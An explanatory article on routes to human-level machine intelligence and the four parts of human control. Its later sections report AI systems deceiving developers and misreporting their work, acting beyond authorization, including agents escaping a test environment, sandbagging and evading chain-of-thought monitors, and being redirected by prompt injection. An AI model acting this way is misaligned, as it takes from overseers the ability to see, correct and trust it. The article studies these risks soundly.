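# Routes to human-level machine intelligence and what each means for human control

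## What human level, a route and control mean

Human-level machine intelligence is a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Cognitive tasks are mental tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating or learning a new job. Engineers and journalists mostly call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people in virtually all of these tasks.

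Philosophers and futurists wrote about machines with human-level intelligence long before anyone could try to build one, and they disagreed about how it would happen. Some expected programmers to make a mind from scratch. Others expected engineers to copy a human brain into software or to merge people with machines. Most of the effort now goes into training large models, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2026, senior people in the industry began to claim that machines had already reached human level.

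The route people take to human-level machine intelligence affects how much control they have afterwards. A software copy of a person would have that person's wishes, while a trained model has whatever its training instilled, which its makers may not have intended. Arguments about this tend to go wrong early because people mean different things by "human level" and "control".

### Where to put the bar

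*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. This matches "Competent AGI" on the five-level scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2024, which rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs. People grow more capable as their tools and schooling improve, so Genewein and colleagues fix the comparison at today's individuals to keep the standard from rising indefinitely.

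The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, uses a far more demanding definition: the system must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This raises the comparison from the median person to a top-tenth professional, but the change from "most" to "every" is probably bigger. A system that is useless at many things can still meet DeepMind's definition, but falling short in one occupation is enough to fail the institute's. A machine that beat nine in ten lawyers and programmers would still fail if it made a poor marriage counsellor.

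Some definitions of human-level AI use quite different tests. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and added that Fridman "didn't say forever". Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers accept this definition, which is narrower than matching the range of human abilities. Older tests often required a physical body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that could grease a car and play office politics. It also describes the later "coffee test", in which a machine must make a pot of coffee in a stranger's home.

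Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared it with human performance in nearly every domain that people care about. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a superintelligence must reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and must take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't first build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. A system that only matched experts in everything would fall in the wide range between the median person and this standard.

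Beneath the labels there is a continuum. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 a score for the general intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable task μ. V(π, μ) is how well the agent π does at the task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide. The scale has no step at the human level, so any threshold there is a choice. Because the score is a total, two agents with the same score can be good at quite different things.

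### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide for themselves (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing industry critic, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang plainly did, since by his own count OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2026).

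Marcus's weightier objection, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, was that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society, a research association, checked both statements a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

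The best evidence available was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation. It puts a player in an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

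The gap between them comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, every model gets the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter, far above its best result under the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

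Which number counts depends on the question. To compare models, it has to be 62.7%, and the fair comparison is with Sol's 7.8% under the same harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared 99.9% with 7.8%. For judging whether a machine system has reached human level, the case for 99.9% is fairly good. A person keeps a train of thought from one move to the next, so a test that breaks it at every turn may underrate a capable player. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns about such false negatives, where the test-taker looks stupid only because the procedure is strange. ARC Prize, however, believes a future AGI should be able to manage under the bare conditions too, deciding for itself what is worth writing down.

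ARC Prize, which built the test, did not treat even the higher score as proof of AGI, writing, "We are not claiming that it is AGI." It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well on efficiency, and under the adapter it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the games cannot establish whether it can acquire any skill a human can, because their rules are fixed and their goals closed, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures one specific part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

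Other results support the same conclusion. The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Astra at launch no higher on its broad index than the model Astra replaced, though the firm introduced a harder version of the index the next day. Days after the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A different, more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. The AGI Society sensibly argues that achievements spread across several systems do not amount to one general system.

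Marcus has a bar of his own. In December 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage eight of them by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they say that four are within reach of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the best people can do, including writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A system must therefore pass at least two of the hardest four, which almost no human would. Both men say that passing eight would be strong evidence of generality, but a failure would leave open whether the system had reached human level. Forrester complains that critics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence, and the complaint is fair for this list. Marcus was still right about Huang, because an announcement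 that sets no bar cannot be true or false.

If human level means matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, the claim that today's best systems have reached it is reasonable but unproven. Nobody has listed the tasks that "most" refers to, let alone tested a system and a sample of ordinary people on them.

### Why ability is uneven

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Elon Musk took this as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that machines still cannot drive everywhere unaided, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an untrained eight-year-old. He called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" in a post that NDTV's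 *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces.

The proof looks likely to stand. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful runs, though they still describe the claim as awaiting independent verification. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain". But the proof does not establish what Musk wanted it to. Genewein and colleagues exclude systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and one theorem falls within a single domain. LeCun's examples are largely physical, so they count against superintelligence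 under Bostrom's broad definition but hardly at all under a definition limited to desk work.

AI performance is uneven at desk work too. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of long assignments. From one prompt, the model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard that had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. It wrote a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before launch because he doubted that it could run the sales and marketing. Its economics paper had a clever design but ran to 182 pages, because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Its website on a notoriously hard poetry course was accurate but joyless. Mollick could get such faults fixed in minutes, but the model had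 not noticed them itself. He calls this "Jagged AGI", and his bar is most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which is well above the median person.

Part of the explanation is probably how models learn. They improve fastest where training can mark answers right or wrong cheaply and many times over. In mathematics, a computer can check each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, and programmers can run their code against tests. No such check exists for joylessness. Another part is what current models lack. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has named continuous learning and memory among the missing pieces, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By default, a model does not update what it knows from new experience, and it can lose track of a long task. It might therefore do well when it starts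 a job but not improve with practice.

Some of the unevenness in machine abilities also comes from measuring them against human abilities. People find walking easy and long division hard because of human biology, and there is no reason to expect the same order of difficulty for a machine.

A machine at human level will therefore have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from a person's. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. They mention OpenAI's work on finding security flaws autonomously, which found nearly a thousand in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted the patches. Software with that skill could already be hard to contain even if it were uneven at other tasks, so the problem of control may arise before anyone settles the definition of AGI.

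### Routes, and what they are not

A route is a kind of process by which human-level machine intelligence could come about. Six have serious advocates or a serious literature:

- Companies can train ever more capable models, with more data and computing power, until one of them does most cognitive tasks.
- AI can help to make better AI, which then helps more with the next round, a process known as recursive self-improvement.
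- Engineers can scan a particular brain in detail and write software that reproduces its function, which is whole brain emulation.
- A person and a machine can merge, perhaps through a device that reads and writes brain signals, so closely that they think and act as one agent.
- People and AI systems can remain separate agents and do tasks jointly, as a cooperative human-AI system.
- Many AI systems can form a collective whose joint ability exceeds that of any one of them.

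In a merger or a cooperative system, a person is part of what reaches human level, so it is debatable how far the result is *machine* intelligence. The routes can also combine. Genewein and colleagues describe four other pathways, from AGI to superintelligence, and stress that several may run at once.

We can infer little about the result from the route. An emulation of an average office worker and a trained model might do equally well on a broad set of tests, even though only the emulation would remember a childhood. Speed is a separate matter. Self-improvement could in principle take months or decades, and people would have a much better chance to react if it took decades.

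A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines what is being forecast. Brockman says AGI is here now. Hassabis said in December 2025 that it was five to ten years away, suggested around 2030 by May 2026, and has since moved to 2028 or 2029, Tom's Guide reports. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median of 2061, but they were forecasting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they answered before the recent run of progress. Some of this spread is real disagreement about the pace of progress, but a good deal of it comes from people forecasting different events. We also can't work out from a date who will be able to switch the system off.

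### What control means

Control is people's ability to set a system's aims, see what it does, correct or stop it, and keep enough power for the correction to count. Each part can fail while the others hold, so it helps to ask four questions:

1. Where do the aims come from?
2. Can people see what the system does?
3. Can they correct or stop it?
4. Do they keep the power to do so?

The Riemann proof is a harmless case in which the first two are already difficult. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, so people have to check that they wrote down what they meant. Instructions to an AI system need the same check, and there is usually no equivalent of Lean to confirm that the system carried them out.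 Seeing what the system did is also difficult, because the machine-written draft of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. Lack of understanding is tolerable for a theorem, which can be verified anyway, but much less so for, say, a plan to reorganise a country's electricity supply, where no program can certify the outcome.

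Correcting a system depends on seeing what it does. Mollick could correct Fable in minutes only because he had looked at its output and knew what good work was like. People forget that control also depends on power. A government may have a working off switch for a system that runs its tax collection, hospitals and air defence, but find after ten years that it can't realistically use it because nobody left on the staff can do these jobs.

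Alignment is the match between what a system actually pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. It is a property of the system, whereas control describes people's position in relation to the system. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that shows the difference. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in normal use, and Astra did so 0% of the time. These figures, which are OpenAI's own, are evidence about alignment. The safeguards are a form of control, because they are meant to work even if the model's inclinations are bad.

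Suppose a fully aligned system pursues exactly what people want for themselves. It runs the power grid and medical research, it has spread across so many data centres that nobody could shut it down, and everything goes well. Its aims came from people, and it may even report openly on what it does. But people do not control it, because nobody has the power to correct it. It might step aside if they asked, but then their control would last only as long as its goodwill, which they might have misjudged. They might also change their minds about what they want. Control is worth having apart from alignment because it still works if people were wrong about the system's alignment.

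The opposite case is an obedient system with one owner. It does whatever she says, shows her everything and stops when she tells it to. If "people" means the owner, all four answers are as good as they could be, but for everyone else they are terrible. Humans would remain in control of such a system, but that should not reassure anyone except the owner. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse, and a sufficiently capable obedient system would remove that need.

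Each of the four questions must also specify who has control, because the answer can differ for the user, the company, the state and the public, even for the same system at the same time. This already happens in a small way. When ARC Prize ran Astra under the harness that gave the 99.9% result, the model's reasoning passed from one request to the next in an OpenAI format that the foundation could not read.

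## Training ever more capable models

Training is the route that companies are actually taking, and every system that anyone has seriously called human-level came from it.

### How developers train a model

A model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. It tends to give the model a grasp of physics, even though nobody sets out to teach it, because understanding physics helps the model predict the next line of a worked physics problem.

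A pretrained model continues text, which is of little use for getting a job done, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have begun to use more computation than pretraining.

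More computation also helps after training. A model can write out a long chain of thought before it answers, or produce several answers and choose among them. It can also use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, for work it does badly by itself. The model's parameters normally don't change while it works, so it keeps nothing from that work unless software saves notes for it to read later.

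### What the scaling law predicts

Companies have spent heavily on pretraining because its results are unusually predictable. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average prediction error per token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at about 406, B at about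 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. By the formula, its limited size added 0.05 to its loss and its limited text added 0.25, so Gopher was much too big for its data. The team then trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did perform better.

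Gopher gave the right token a probability of about 13.6% on a geometric average, and Chinchilla about 14.4%. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored about seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the formula, because L is an average over every token of ordinary text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular skill. For the same reason, the formula can't predict how well a model can deceive people.

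Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per token, that rises to about 60%. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses that attribute some previously reported "emergent" abilities to this kind of scoring. The jump is still real for a user who needs the whole answer, or for an attacker who needs every step of a break-in to work.

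### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to 10.

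Only the hardware figure is well established. One estimate for recent models puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which on its own would raise the total to 22.5. Investment may also be growing faster. *Our latest work* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, although two such fast-growing companies are not a representative sample. But investment cannot outgrow the economy for ever, and if it stopped growing, the total would fall to 4.5.

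Because growth compounds, doubling any one factor changes the result after ten years about a thousandfold. The estimate is good evidence that effective compute will grow greatly over the next few years, but it is nearly useless for predicting effective compute in 2036.

Ten times the computation also removes only about 30% of the avoidable error, even if developers divide it between N and D in the best way. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to N × D, and with the best division, both of the shrinking terms in the scaling law fall in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the total computation. With the constants above, the exponent is about −0.15. But small changes in loss can matter a lot, as with Chinchilla, and Genewein and colleagues think that ability could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between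 while effective compute grows exponentially.

### Progress since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability more directly. It combines results from more than fifty benchmarks in a statistical model that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

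Globaia's chart of Epoch's data shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026. The first figure is uncertain, since older Epoch tables put GPT-4 closer to 126. With either figure, the rise is more than twice the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Most of the progress is recent. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. According to Epoch AI, the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The gap suggests that much of the progress came from a change in method rather than from scaling up the old one, though the 6-point figure may be too low if developers stopped putting their best work into models without reasoning.

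The index is strong evidence that progress has not stalled, but much weaker evidence of how far models are from human level, because its scale doesn't mark where a typical person would score. Benchmarks also favour questions whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning improves performance most on those questions.

### Whether the recipe is enough

Hardly anyone thinks that bigger pretraining runs alone will be enough. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that even the full recipe falls short of AGI, though OpenAI's president evidently disagrees. Hassabis finds memory and continuous learning missing from current models, which are also unreliable at making decisions in interactive settings. Epoch AI tested learning with a complex board game, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI seems to struggle to learn from experience.

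Researchers disagree about what it would take to fill such gaps. Genewein and colleagues call work on a missing piece an *evolution* of the paradigm if a large research community is already pursuing it with frontier-scale models. A *paradigm shift* would be more drastic, such as an entirely new architecture or a new way of adjusting parameters, and they expect one mainly if the current approach reaches a limit. This distinction helps with forecasting, since people can extrapolate from work in progress but cannot predict when someone will have a new idea. But it classifies solutions by how many people are looking for them rather than by how much they differ from current methods. If somebody solved continual learning with a method that made today's training obsolete, a forecaster could still call it an evolution, which makes the claim that the current paradigm will evolve into AGI hard to refute.

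Theory gives this route modest support. An ideal predictor of all computable data, combined with an ideal planner, would be the best possible general agent on average, and pretraining can be seen as a crude approximation of that predictor. Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to the route, but they concede that the argument is incomplete. No computer can run the ideal agent, and its optimality doesn't establish how well a practical approximation would perform.

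Models are outgrowing the supply of good human text, a problem known as the data wall. By one estimate, this supply will run out later this decade. If the amount of training data, D, stops growing, the scaling law's B/D^β term, which is the loss due to limited data, stays the same however large the model gets.

Models can write more text to train on, but their performance levels off or gets worse when researchers train them repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. It works better to use computation to improve the output first. DeepMind's game program AlphaZero used its current best guesses to search many moves ahead, then trained on the results to improve its next guesses. Simulations and users' interactions with AI can also supply training data.

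AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to determine who had won. Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that language models lack similar outside checks on whether text is true, such as a payment that clears or a shipment that arrives, rather than text itself. They work at Alibaba, and their conclusion that commercial supply platforms are an especially good source of such checks favors their employer, but the diagnosis seems right. It implies that this shortage will limit progress less in mathematics than in subjects where the truth is slow or expensive to establish.

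**The abstraction barrier.** Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that systems trained on human products may only recombine human concepts. The DeepMind report considers it highly improbable that a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. On this view, AI succeeds so quickly on benchmarks because they test concepts that people have already worked out.

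The philosophical support for this is weaker than the thought experiment. Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) is about consciousness. It argues that a physical process counts as computation only under a description, and that the description needs an experiencing agent to divide continuous physics into meaningful states. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends him, stresses that his main target is the claim that AI systems can be conscious. Some philosophers define a computation by the causal organisation of the machine that runs it. The same paper replies that different machines can share that organisation, so somebody still has to decide which machines count as the same.

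Even if all of this is correct, it limits what AI can discover only if forming new concepts requires consciousness. A machine without conscious experience might still find a variable that nobody had thought of and that predicts the data better. The thought experiment doesn't depend on Lerchner's philosophy, but it sets an odd standard, because no single person went from the science of 1600 to relativity either; that took many people three centuries of experiments. The median person has never invented a concept like force, so the barrier is an objection to reaching superintelligence by this route, but hardly to reaching human-level intelligence. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of systems might overcome the barrier together, and that learning from raw sensor data might remove it.

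Yann LeCun thinks that predicting words, as language models do, is the wrong foundation for human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. They would predict abstract features of a scene and ignore details such as the movement of every leaf. He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, as much as all the text used to train the largest language models.

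But the number of bytes is a poor measure of what anyone can learn from them. Most visual input repeats what the eye received a moment earlier, and people blind from birth reach human-level intelligence without any. Developers also train current models on images and video, and Genewein and colleagues consider world models an evolution of the paradigm.

LeCun's second argument is that errors accumulate. If every token carries a small independent chance of a fatal mistake, the chance that a long answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. Ding and Wang apply the same arithmetic to agents in unreliable environments. With a 90% chance of success at each step, an agent completes six steps only 53% of the time. But their formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent can't retry. Claude's enormous draft of the Riemann proof would be impossible if errors accumulated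 uncorrected, but a proof checker can reject a bad step and the model can then try again. LeCun's argument still largely holds where nothing can check the steps this way, as in a long negotiation or a business plan.

This disagreement is partly about what "language model" means. LeCun and DeepMind agree that a pure text predictor won't be enough. But if the term includes systems that use reinforcement learning, tools, images and planning, LeCun's objection covers much less of what companies now build.

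None of these objections seems to rule out reaching human-level intelligence this way, if that means matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. The failure to learn from practice is probably the most serious gap.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to make this kind of learning the centre of AI. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that human data can take a system only about as far as people have already got. They propose agents that learn continuously from their own experience over months or years, with rewards based on the measurable consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for instance, would learn from the user's sleep and heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. If experts score plans before anyone has tried them, the agent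 can never find plans that are better than the experts realise.

Learning from experience directly addresses both the data wall and the abstraction barrier. It already works in mathematics, where DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated some 100 million more. It will be slower elsewhere. For example, it would take decades to learn whether a health assistant's advice prevents heart disease. In the meantime the assistant must be rewarded for a proxy. If that proxy is a low resting heart rate, the assistant might learn to recommend beta blockers even to users who don't need them. Silver and Sutton propose using the user's feedback to adjust the reward over time.

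"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that an agent that pursues long-term goals by itself gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that an agent that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. The paper also sees two benefits for safety. Such an agent could notice that people are unhappy and change course, and the time needed to gain real-world experience limits how fast it can improve. The second benefit is more convincing, because an agent that notices displeasure could learn to hide the behavior that causes it instead of stopping.

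### Where a trained model's aims come from

Developers choose the data, the tasks, the marking scheme and whether to start each training run, but they can't write the aims they want into the model's parameters. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and quite different aims can score equally well. For example, if a marking program only reads a model's report on its work, a model that does the work and one that merely claims to have done it will get the same marks. Developers then have to find out which kind of model they have made, mostly by testing its behaviour.

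OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI presumably did not intend any of this behavior.

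Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, while keeping the same base model. An engineer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by changing the faulty line, but here the developer trains the model again and retests it. If the test rewards reports that look honest, training could make the model more honest or better at concealing deception. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

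A model can also take on aims from strangers through prompt injection. It receives its user's instructions and the web pages it reads as the same kind of input, so it can follow text on a page as if the user had written it. Models have become more resistant to this, but Genewein and colleagues mention work suggesting that some vulnerability may be unavoidable in a good predictor.

### What people can see, and what they can stop

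Nobody can tell what a model is planning by inspecting its billions of parameters. Researchers can find some structure in them, but developers still rely heavily on the chain of thought, in which a model does much of its reasoning in ordinary language. A monitoring program can read this text and flag it if the model writes about cheating. This monitoring works only as long as the model needs to write such thoughts down and does so fairly openly.

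OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may work mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do so but not how likely it is to do so without instruction.

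The same overview calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, a model that reveals less in its chain of thought could draw fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's monitoring also covers actions, which are harder to hide, and other tests also suggest better alignment, so some of the improvement is probably real. Still, each loss of visibility into a model's reasoning makes later claims about alignment harder to check. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

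Changes in design could make models' reasoning harder to follow. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more processing before producing any text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because they expect competitors to take the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Genewein and colleagues list this sort of recurrence among the possible ways to fill the gaps in today's models, so progress towards human-level intelligence may also make models' reasoning less visible.

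The ability to stop is stronger, at least before release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it briefly paused training of its most capable systems after several security incidents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Frozen parameters also help, because a model that passed its tests in March has the same parameters in June, and a company can go back to an older version. Learning in use is the most obvious ability that models still lack for human-level intelligence, but it would remove this advantage. Control would be harder because, after some months of experience, a model would no longer be the one that anyone had tested.

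All this control belongs to the developer. Users can stop using a model, but they have no say over the next training run, and the public has little. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a voluntary alternative in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outsiders on site can learn things that a press release would leave out, but they cannot stop a training run unless the company or a government gives them that power.

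For now, the cost of training frontier models limits how many companies would need supervision. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs fall fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At that rate, a government that relies on supervising a handful of companies would have at most six to ten years to find another way to control the abilities those companies have now.

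## Self-improving systems and the intelligence explosion argument

Recursive self-improvement has arguably begun in a weak form, because companies now use their models to help train the next ones. In an intelligence explosion, this process would speed up with each round instead of fading out. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an explosion as years of progress in months or less. The group includes senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics. They focus on software because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

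### What a self-improving system changes

People use "self-improvement" to mean different things. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) sort them by what changes: the model's weights (its parameters), its training data, its training objective, its architecture or its code.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights | A model learns to predict text that people wrote |
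| Self-training | Weights, data | A model learns from its own solutions that pass a check |
| Self-challenge | Weights, data | A model invents new problems and learns to solve them |
| Self-evaluation | Weights, data, objective | A model grades its own answers, and training rewards high grades |
| Self-modification | Weights, objective, architecture, code | A program searches for better learning algorithms |
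| Recursive self-improvement | All five | Still theoretical when they wrote |

The first row is self-improvement only in a weak sense, because a program that people wrote makes all the changes. Synthetic data and grading by models are already standard in frontier training, but work on systems that change their own architecture or code is at an early stage. Weston and Foerster prefer to keep people involved as research partners, an approach they call co-improvement.

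Genewein and colleagues ask instead how an improvement passes from one generation to the next, and they describe three ways. The first is design, such as new code or a new chip, much as human abilities once changed through genes. The second is accumulated data, which works like human culture. Once a model has written a proof or a useful tool, later models can use it without repeating the work. The third is division of labour. Einstein, for example, could not have discovered general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Division of labour probably contributes the least for now, because groups of AI systems gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

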